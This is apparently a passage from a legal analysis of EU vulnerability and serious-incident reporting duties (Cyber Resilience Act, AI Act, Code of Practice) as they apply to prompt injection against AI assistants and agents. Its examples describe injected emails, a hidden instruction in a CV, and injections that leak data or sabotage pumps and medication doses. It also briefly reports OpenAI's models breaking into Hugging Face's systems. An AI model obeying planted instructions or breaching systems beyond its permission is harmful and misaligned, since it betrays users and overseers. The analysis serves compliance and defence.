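The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, contains the duties on vulnerabilities that the AI Act lacks. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must identify and document vulnerabilities in their products, including in components from other companies, and fix them without delay. They must also have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, provide a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities, and publish information about vulnerabilities once an update fixes them. These duties also cover flaws that nobody has exploited, and they last for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

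Manufacturers must also test their products regularly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises the Commission's guidance of July 2026, explains that manufacturers must consider whether new threats require new tests, and that repeating the same tests unchanged isn't enough. This requirement suits prompt injection because testing against a fixed list of known attacks reveals little about a defence.

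Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, a requirement that applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. That basis matters for products built on language models, which are known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, because a very literal reading of the requirement would ban them. According to the guidance, nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely. Orrick says the manufacturer must still reduce the remaining risk enough to meet the essential requirements. If no available measure achieves that, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

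This resembles the approach in Article 9 of the AI Act, and it limits manufacturers' discretion. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) points out that a company can't justify a remaining risk merely by its costs or its own appetite for risk, or use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem on to the customer. For example, an email assistant that follows strangers' instructions wouldn't become acceptable just because its manual told users to open only trusted messages.

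The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. The manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* and from *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

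| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer files each report once on ENISA's platform, and the report normally goes to both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team, which shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the platform was live by 14 September. Many companies may not have been ready. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey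 by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law.

These notifications go to the authorities, although Brombach (2026) describes them as public in *CRA Reporting*. They don't automatically appear in the EU's public vulnerability database, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026), but the manufacturer must inform affected users. In exceptional circumstances, the national team can delay sharing a report with other countries. This could help with prompt injection, because a report may describe a working attack that no update fully stops.

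A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The 24 hours start once the manufacturer has made a prompt initial assessment and is reasonably certain. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency takes the view that a published exploit isn't enough if nobody has observed a real attack. Microsoft would therefore not have had to report EchoLeak as an actively exploited vulnerability, since it knew of no use against customers. The same goes for the researcher's sentence in the CV. Manufacturers can report such flaws and near misses voluntarily.

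An incident counts as severe if it could impair the product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, whether or not it causes the kinds of harm that the AI Act lists. If attackers used an injection to copy confidential files from a single company, the assistant's manufacturer would probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours, even if the theft fell outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

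### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Whether the law covers an AI application depends mainly on how customers get it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, apps that users download and install are products with digital elements under the guidance, and so are browser extensions. A web application that users reach only through a browser isn't, unless it supports the functioning of such a product. A coding agent that runs on a programmer's laptop is therefore covered, while an equally powerful one that runs in a browser tab may not be, even though the same malicious web page could hijack both.

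An app's model is usually in scope too. The legal definition includes "remote data processing solutions", for which SCHUTZWERK sets out three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. A chatbot's phone app, for example, can't answer questions without the language model in a data centre. If one company makes both, the model service probably counts as part of the product, even when it runs on rented servers. DIGITALEUROPE had complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the law's wording could cover cloud services in general, although its recitals seem to exclude them. The guidance resolves much of this uncertainty, though it isn't binding.

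The outcome is different when a small firm builds an app on another company's model. Because the firm didn't design the model, the model service is an outside dependency, and the firm must assess its risks as it would for any component. A developer that offers its model only over the internet isn't supplying a product with digital elements, so it has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for that service, even if hundreds of covered apps depend on it.

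If the developer offers a pure cloud service, it may have duties under NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations (DLA Piper, 2026). NIS2 also requires organisations to handle vulnerabilities and report significant incidents, but it regulates how they protect the networks and systems behind their services and has no rules for product design.

Models that anyone can download are harder to classify. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, but a model's weights are numbers. A company that sells weights together with the code to run them is probably selling a product. The law generally doesn't cover someone who gives away open-source software and makes no money from it. Orrick says the Commission may issue further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact, which could settle the point.

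### Numbering, scoring and patching an injection

Vulnerability management works best when a specific flaw in a specific product disappears with a specific update. Prompt injection often doesn't behave like that.

The CVE catalogue numbers publicly known vulnerabilities so that companies and authorities can tell whether they are talking about the same flaw. Participating software makers usually assign the numbers for their own products. EchoLeak's number identifies a particular weakness in Copilot. A number for the general tendency of language models to follow planted instructions would be of little use, because no company could ever mark it as fixed. The catalogue's rules generally count flaws separately if developers can fix them separately. This rule works for an image link that leaks data but not for the wording of an attack, since retraining might stop thousands of wordings at once and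 miss one that someone invents the next day.

Whether prompt injection counts as one vulnerability or many has legal consequences, even though neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act makes a duty depend on a CVE number. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer needn't report a vulnerability if it already knew of the active exploitation before 11 September 2026. If prompt injection were a single vulnerability, a manufacturer that knew attackers had hijacked its assistant before that date would never have to report another such attack under this rule. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, so it makes more sense to treat each exploitable route through a product, such as the route from an incoming email to an outgoing web request, as a separate vulnerability. A company might still argue that new wording on a known route isn't a new vulnerability, but a successful attack could then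 be reportable as a severe incident.

CVSS, the usual ten-point scale for severity, is based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to click on something, and how much data or control the attacker gains. It does not include a success rate, so an injection that works once in 200 attempts can get the same score as one that always works. A company that ranks its repairs should therefore also consider how often the attack succeeds and how many agents it could reach. Scores also depend on who assigns them, as they did for EchoLeak. Each score describes a flaw in one product, so the same injection can need different scores in different products.

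Retraining can make an attack much less likely to succeed without removing the vulnerability. If it lowers the success rate from 20% to 2%, an attacker who emails 10,000 assistants still hijacks about 200 of them, down from 2,000. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules can accommodate this, because Article 14 counts the 14 days for the final report from when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, and retraining or a new filter would be a mitigating measure. The duty to fix vulnerabilities is harder to meet with a lower success rate alone, especially if the company could close the route completely in ordinary code, for instance by stopping the assistant from loading images from outside addresses.

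Retraining can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. In law, a "substantial modification" makes the updated software a new product. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a security update doesn't usually count as one, but it can if it creates cybersecurity risks that the original assessment didn't foresee. A company that replaces its assistant's model to stop one injection should rerun its other security tests before treating the update as minor.

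**Shared weaknesses.** One finding can affect many products. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a single template worked on nine models. The effects of a successful injection still depend on each product's tools and permissions, and the Cyber Resilience Act treats components similarly. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability from a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. It must still deal with the vulnerability and tell the component's maintainer, unless the maintainer already knows. It isn't entirely clear whether a model that the manufacturer only reaches over the internet counts as a component under this rule.

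Firms that use a model can't rely on its developer to warn them about vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require developers outside its scope to tell customers about an injection that another customer has reported. Article 53 of the AI Act may help, because it requires developers to keep their information for these firms up to date, but it sets no deadline for updates.

### How bug bounties treat injection

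The law leaves most unexploited injections to voluntary reporting, so the terms of companies' bounty programmes strongly influence which ones researchers look for. Google's programme for AI products, which opened in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product take a harmful action or leak private data, including through indirect injection. It excludes jailbreaks and direct injections that only affect what the model writes. OpenAI opened a safety bounty in March 2026 that covers third-party injections if they hijack a user's agent to do harm or reveal sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time, and the programme excludes general jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty for model safety has concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many topics.

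Google and OpenAI thus pay for an injection only if it does something in a product beyond fooling the model. This is sensible, because otherwise they would have to pay for an endless supply of new wordings. OpenAI's reliability threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes attacks that succeed less often, even those that could reach many agents.

The sentence in the CV would easily pass the reliability test, but it wouldn't be used to steal anything. The small firm that sells the recruitment assistant also may not have a bounty programme. Until December 2027, neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act requires the firm even to publish an address where the researcher could report the flaw. If the assistant runs only in a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act probably won't require one after that either.

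## When a model provider must report a serious incident

A company rarely has to report a prompt injection that nobody has used in an attack. But once someone has been seriously harmed, the developer of the model involved may have only days to tell the AI Office.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the full wording, which requires a report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, as appropriate, to national authorities, but sets no deadline in days. The duty falls on providers of models, but lawmakers wrote the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) for AI systems.

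### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that exist to protect fundamental rights
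- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider has to report a serious incident only if the harm has actually occurred. The duty to manage systemic risk also covers reasonably foreseeable harm, so a provider may work to reduce a danger that it never has to report as an incident.

But the harm doesn't have to be systemic. A single death can be a serious incident, even if its cause could never affect the EU market as a whole. So an injection too ordinary to pose a systemic risk could still lead to a report if, for example, it made a medical assistant recommend a fatal dose.

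According to DLA Piper, many of the terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and industry has criticised them widely. For example, a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. If an attack cuts off a city's electricity for a day, the disruption is arguably reversible, in which case the attack would count only if it also caused another of the listed harms. But an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations doesn't have to be serious, so the definition, read literally, covers a recruitment tool unlawfully rejecting one applicant because of her age.

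The rights category is probably the most important one for prompt injection, because many injections steal data and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. If an injected email makes an assistant leak patients' records, the leak may involve an infringement of data protection law. The leak alone doesn't prove an infringement, because the law requires appropriate security and an organisation can suffer a breach despite having it. The theft of sales figures is harder to fit into the definition, because it would probably have to count as serious harm to property, and the Act doesn't settle whether copying information harms property.

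### Applying the definition to models

A model's provider must report at least some incidents in systems that contain its model, because recital 115 of the Act requires a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The recital rules out the strictest reading, under which only an AI system can have a serious incident. That reading would also make Article 55(1)(c) nearly pointless.

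Paragraph 103 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaces "system" with "model", so a serious incident is any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four kinds of harm. The paragraph also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not in Article 3(49).

The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) doesn't define "serious incident", and its glossary gives priority to the definitions in Article 3 of the Act. Its reporting deadlines depend on whether the "involvement" of the signatory's model led to the harm. That word suits prompt injection because a signatory can't avoid reporting by arguing that its model worked normally and only followed the instructions it received.

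The difference between a model and a system rarely matters for agents, since a model with tools and an interface is already part of a system. It matters more when someone steals a model's weights from a server. Nothing malfunctions in that case, and the theft may not involve an AI system.

**Incidents before release.** Developers test their most capable models internally before selling them, and an agent can do harm during a test. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. The reporting duty therefore seems to cover incidents that occur while a developer is testing an upgrade to a model already on the market.

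A wholly new model is a harder case, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. Recital 115's reference to "development" supports this warning, but a recital can't override an exclusion in an article.

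### How signatories track incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code sets out how signatories should meet this duty. Under Measure 9.1, they must consider the same monitoring methods as for systemic risks. They must also review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

Signatories must also make it easier for customers, users and other outsiders to report incidents to them or to the authorities. The Code requires signatories to tell people about direct reporting channels only "if available". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, slightly overstates this duty when it summarises it as enabling reports through "clear channels".

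Developers need this outside information because they often can't see the harm. Suppose a small firm runs its recruitment assistant on a developer's hosted model. The developer may be able to see the text that goes in and out, but not that an applicant was unlawfully denied a job. If the firm has downloaded an open model instead, the developer can't see the text either.

### What a report contains

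Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information. The initial report must include the first seven, as far as the signatory knows them:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. what material is available about the model's involvement
6. what the signatory has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

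Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the signatory's monitoring. If the signatory doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. More severe incidents call for more detail.

In the root cause analysis, the signatory must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. For a prompt injection, the report should therefore include the injected text, if the developer has it. But the text may be in an email on a customer's server, and the customer may have deleted it.

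Samwald and colleagues anticipate this in a recital, which warns that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident. Signatories should therefore start recording it beforehand. For a developer of email agents, this could mean keeping records of what its agents read, which conflicts with the aim of storing as little private correspondence as possible. The Code requires signatories to keep the information they gather for at least five years, subject to other EU law, but it doesn't specify how much of an agent's activity they should log.

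### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report by the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

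Weekends presumably count, since the Code uses "business days" elsewhere but "days" here. Exceptional circumstances can justify a later report. If an incident fits more than one row, the signatory should meet the shortest deadline, because each row applies independently. The deadlines are maximums, and Article 55 still requires a report without undue delay, so a developer that has all the facts on the first day would be unwise to wait until the fifteenth.

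While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, even if the weakness itself remains. Otherwise, a signatory might have to send updates about a prompt injection incident forever.

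Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent at a water company permanently wreck the controls of its main pumps. On 10 March, the company tells a model developer that the agent ran on the developer's model. The developer must send its initial report by 12 March. If it reports on that day, updates are due by 9 April and 7 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July.

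If the same injected text had hit several water companies, the developer could have included the later incidents in its reports on the first, as long as they fell within the reporting period and the developer met the first incident's deadlines.

Providers that haven't signed the safety and security chapter, such as Meta, don't have these deadlines. They must still report serious incidents without undue delay, and the AI Office would probably use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark. Some smaller signatories may be exempt from parts of the reporting commitments.

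### What starts the clock

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident", not when the harm occurs or when the signatory first hears of the incident. For the provider of a high-risk system, the outer time limit under Article 73 runs from awareness of the incident itself, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, so a model's provider can have more time.

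The signatory must report if it establishes a causal link between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The Code attaches no probability to this phrase, which needn't mean that the link is more likely than not. An indirect link is enough, for instance if a doctor acts on the model's bad advice.

The two tests can conflict, because a developer can know that its model was involved long before it suspects that the model did anything wrong. Suppose a hospital patient dies, and the hospital tells the developer on 1 June that it was using an assistant built on the developer's model. The developer finds nothing unusual in the logs until 20 June, when an engineer discovers an injected instruction that changed the patient's dose. On a strict reading, the ten-day deadline passed on 11 June, before the developer had any reason to report.

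It would be fairer to count the deadline from when the developer has grounds for suspicion, but the Code doesn't expressly allow this. A developer in that position would have a good argument that the circumstances were exceptional. If it is unsure early on what part the model played in the death, it is safer to report the incident and record the cause as unknown.

Because reporting deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, developers could also have a reason not to look for incidents. Measure 9.1 reduces this incentive, since a signatory that doesn't monitor for incidents breaks its commitments even if it never learns of one.

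### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow Commitment 9, so they cover the same details of the harm, the model's involvement, the causes and the response. The Commission wanted to promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). According to act legal, one would expect a clear field for the report's status (initial, intermediate or final), which suggests that the template lacks one. Developers should state the status themselves, because a missing root cause analysis is normal in an initial report but makes a final one incomplete.

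The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that all providers, including those that haven't signed the Code, must send their reports through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform for documents.

Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which notifying a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a sanction. However, it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. A report can still give the Commission reason to look for an infringement.

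### Whether a breach counts if it causes none of the four harms

The five-day deadline is the only one that covers a type of incident not listed in Article 3(49). If thieves copy an advanced model's weights but have not yet used them, nobody has been hurt, no infrastructure has failed, and it is debatable whether the developer's property has been damaged. It is therefore unclear whether the developer has to report the theft within five days, or at all.

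The narrow view is that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that otherwise qualify as serious incidents. Commitment 9 is about serious incidents, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority over competing interpretations. The deadline would still have a purpose, because the developer would have five days instead of ten to report a breach that led to a death, and five instead of 15 to report one that led to an infringement of data protection law. If the thieves only kept a copy of the weights, no report would be due.

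On the wider view, the breach is reportable in itself. Measure 9.3 lists it as an outcome alongside death. Its first example of such a breach is the exfiltration of model weights, which often harms nobody at first. The drafters would hardly have chosen that example if most thefts fell outside the duty. The European Commission clearly takes the wider view in its guidelines. It states that the duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, and introduces the four statutory harms with the words "apart from this".

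The Commission's reason is that such breaches can affect a provider's duties to reduce systemic risk and secure its model. This explains why the AI Office would want to know about them, but it isn't an interpretation of the definition. Article 3(49) is a closed list, and neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can add to it. The definition refers to AI systems, so it has to be adapted to models anyway, and a court might read it broadly to serve the purpose of Article 55. But adding a fifth category would change the definition much more than replacing "system" with "model".

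The Commission has therefore widened the definition, probably further than the Act allows. A provider fined for not reporting a theft that caused none of the listed harms would have a strong defence, particularly since EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis. But it would have to make that defence in court, after the AI Office had applied its own reading, and most providers would find it easier to report. If the theft undermined a signatory's case that its model is safe, the signatory would probably have to tell the AI Office anyway, by updating its Model Report.

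The two documents also differ on attacks against anyone other than the developer. The guidelines cover breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally means attacks on the developer. The Code has no such limit, so it could cover a model that breaks into another company's network, or an assistant that lets intruders into an employer's files after a prompt injection. If an attack like EchoLeak exposed the trade secrets of hundreds of companies, a signatory might have five days to report it under the Code, while the guidelines might not cover it. Neither document defines when a breach is serious.

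In 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into systems of the company Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required this report. Hennis doubted that it did. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

### How high the threshold should be

Because the threshold is so unclear, companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report when AI escapes control, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI reads the duty fairly narrowly, because the company reported the Hugging Face attack but not two other incidents.

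Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, how far a risk must have materialised, how reporting is enforced, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report. These choices affect each other. Article 55 makes reporting compulsory, and the reports go to the office that enforces the Act, so the duty needs a clear trigger that tells companies when failing to report could lead to a fine. A voluntary and confidential system could cover a much wider range of events.

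There is a good case for a narrow duty, because a broad one could produce too many trivial reports. Suppose agents built on one model read outside content ten million times a day, and one reading in 100,000 leads to a successful injection. That makes 100 injections a day, or 36,500 a year, most of them trivial. If the developer had to report each one, the AI Office would need a large staff to find the few that mattered, and engineers would spend time on forms instead of repairs. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems sets a high threshold for rights infringements to prevent a flood of reports.

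Reports can also create a security risk, because a good report on an injection describes an attack that may still work, possibly against several companies' products, and each additional copy could leak. Other laws already require reports on many of the less severe cases, including the Cyber Resilience Act for exploited vulnerabilities and data protection law for breaches of personal data. A company could reasonably object to reporting the same email theft to a third authority.

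Waiting for harm before requiring a report is a problem because harm depends partly on luck. The same injected text might reach an agent that can only summarise a newsletter or one that controls a pump. If each hijacking independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a listed harm, the chance that 500 hijackings cause none is about 61% (0.999^500). Over those 500 hijackings, the developer might have gathered ample evidence of a dangerous weakness, and the AI Office might have received no incident reports about it.

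The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) requires someone to suffer harm before a provider must report, which conflicts with one of the usual aims of incident reporting. The first objective in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. That guidance doesn't cover Article 55, but the reporting duties in both articles use the same definition.

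The reporting threshold can vary by type of event. If injections only annoy users or expose unimportant data, providers could report regular totals instead of each incident, and the AI Office could still see whether attacks were increasing. Thefts of model weights are rare enough that reporting each one wouldn't overwhelm anyone, and waiting until someone is harmed could make a theft much harder to contain. The Commission's wider reading is therefore sensible policy, but its legal basis is weak. Lawmakers could fix that by adding serious breaches to Article 3(49).

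A voluntary channel, which Wei and Heim consider alongside compulsory thresholds, may suit near misses better. The European Commission already expects providers to report proactively, beyond the duty on serious incidents. But those reports also go to the AI Office, and companies may be less candid with an authority that can fine them.

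## When the provider of a high-risk system must report

When an AI product seriously harms someone, both the company that sells it and the developer of the underlying model may have to report the incident. Article 73 sets out the duty for providers of high-risk systems, and on the better reading this duty does not apply before December 2027. Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 55, but its deadlines are written into the Act and it has several exceptions.

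### Who receives the report

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If a fault in the recruitment assistant harms applicants in France, Spain and Poland, its provider files three reports. If the provider doesn't know where the incident happened, the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 says to report to the authority where the deployer has its place of business. Some countries still have to set up their part of the system, and only a limited number had notified the Commission of their contact points by the summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

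Under Article 75(1a), which the Omnibus added, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to the AI Office instead. These are mainly systems built on a model from the provider's own group of companies, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. For systems built on a group's own model, there are exceptions for products covered by Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions. Under Recital 31, national authorities should stay responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor.

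A company that trains a model and sells its own recruitment assistant reports to the AI Office, while a small firm that licenses the model reports to national authorities. The first company may also owe the AI Office a report under Article 55 about the same incident, and the Omnibus doesn't merge the two reports. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

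### The deadlines

The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement"
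- ten days for a death, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. One version of the definition requires the same operator to commit the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. According to the draft guidance, the event must also be a serious incident. If a recruitment tool unlawfully rejects women in one country, its provider has up to 15 days to report, but may have only two if the tool does so in three countries at once. Software usually behaves the same way wherever a company sells it, so the shorter limit could apply to many infringements of fundamental rights.

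As under the Code of Practice, a provider may learn of a death long before it suspects its own system. The provider has a stronger argument under Article 73 than under the Code that the ten-day reporting period hasn't started, because the definition of a serious incident requires the AI system to have led to the death. A provider that knows only of the death is arguably not yet aware of a serious incident. An authority might still ask why the provider took so long to investigate.

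The provider can submit an incomplete report first. The draft guidance recommends doing this when the provider can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Article 73 requires a complete report afterwards but, unlike the Code of Practice, sets no deadline for it.

The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality authority. National authorities must notify the European Commission immediately of any serious incident, even if they take no action.

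### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The draft guidance gives the provider at most 24 hours to respond to the authorities. Under Article 73(6), it must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

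Read literally, this restricts only investigations, so an emergency repair would be allowed. The draft guidance is much broader and covers any change that could harm the authority's assessment. Its examples include editing log files and updating or reconfiguring the software of the components involved. On that reading, a patch that stops a prompt injection counts as an alteration.

This can conflict with the duty to fix the system. Article 20 requires a provider to correct a system immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act, and an injection that has harmed one customer may soon harm others. But a patch can destroy the best evidence of what happened, because a language model doesn't respond to an attack the same way every time. Suppose an injected text worked 20% of the time before the developer retrained the model and works 2% of the time afterwards. An investigator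 who tries it 20 times on the original model has about a 99% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.8^20). On the retrained model, the chance is only about 33% (1 − 0.98^20), so the investigator could easily conclude that the injection wasn't the cause.

The provider can usually patch the system quickly and still inform the authority first, because it doesn't have to wait for permission. A short message before the patch goes live should be enough, even outside office hours. The provider should also save the original model version, standing instructions, settings and logs, so that the authority can still test the system as it was. A provider that patches a flaw before it has any idea that someone was harmed is very unlikely to be in breach, but the evidence may be lost.

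A firm that rents its model from a developer can't preserve everything by itself, because the developer can replace the hosted model at any time. Article 73 doesn't bind the developer of a model that someone else has built into a high-risk system, so the firm should use the written agreement required by Article 25(4) to make the developer keep the old version available after an incident.

### What the deployer must do

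The deployer, meaning the employer, bank or public authority that uses a system, will often notice the harm first. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duties under Article 73 apply to the deployer instead. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours.

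These two periods leave too little time in the most urgent cases. Suppose a deployer discovers on Monday at 9 a.m. that its system has permanently disabled part of a power grid. If it informs the provider 24 hours later and waits another 24 hours for an answer, the duty to report passes to the deployer on Wednesday at 9 a.m., when the two days allowed for reporting are already over. A deployer in that position should contact the provider straight away and start preparing its own report.

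The words "where applicable, the deployer" in Article 73 probably refer to this kind of case. They could also mean that the provider's deadline starts running when the deployer learns of the incident, but a provider could then miss the deadline before anyone had told it about the incident. The draft guidance doesn't settle the point. Its summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, while its passage on irreversible disruption refers to the "provider/deployer".

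A deployer has to report only what it has identified, and it will rarely identify a rigged ranking. Article 26(5) gives no role to an applicant who suspects one.

### How the draft guidance reads the definition

Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* says the Commission planned to issue guidance in 2026 on reporting serious incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, there was still no final version in the summer, and none appears to have followed by the end of November. The draft is unfinished and has gaps where some of the examples should be.

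The draft is also partly out of date. It gives machinery as an example of a product to which Article 73 applies, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also covers cars and aircraft. Most of the Act, including Article 73, doesn't apply to products in that section.

The draft counts an incident as an indirect cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. This applies even if a human decision came between the incident and the harm.

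The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors or unexpected misuse of the system. That exclusion shouldn't cover indirect prompt injection, although the draft doesn't discuss attacks. An employer who runs a CV through the recruitment assistant is using it as intended, and the applicant who hid an instruction in the CV isn't its user. Hidden instructions are also well known, so a provider would struggle to call them unexpected.

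A disruption is more likely to count as **irreversible** if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, specialised equipment is destroyed and replacements aren't readily available, or a power substation can't be replaced for years. The draft also includes the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. If an injected instruction made an agent delete a hospital's records and their backups, the disruption could be irreversible even if every machine still worked.

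The definition doesn't require infringements of fundamental rights to be severe, but the draft limits reporting to those that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", referring to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

The Commission argues that Article 73 covers only serious incidents, and it wants to avoid receiving too many reports. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out trivial infringements, but not for requiring large-scale harm, because a system that unlawfully denies one family essential benefits can do very serious harm. The draft isn't entirely consistent either, since one of its examples of indirect harm is a single person denied a loan because of an incorrect credit score.

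Under the large-scale test, an applicant who cheats to reach the top of one ranking would almost certainly not trigger a report. An injection that leaked the medical details of 50,000 applicants could trigger one, provided the leak also infringed data protection law.

**Property.** Under the draft, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If an injected instruction damages a machine that cost €200,000, the repair bill should therefore exceed €10,000, and the machine must also be unusable. Other factors in the draft include the property's cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods.

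Copying a company's sales figures would probably not meet this test, because the company can still use them. Deleting the figures would come closer to meeting it, if data counts as property at all.

### Providers that already report under another law

Article 73(9) is meant to prevent double reporting. It applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Under the AI Act, these providers have to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Article 73(10) has a similar rule for medical devices, so the maker of an AI medical assistant that recommends a fatal dose wouldn't have to report the death under Article 73.

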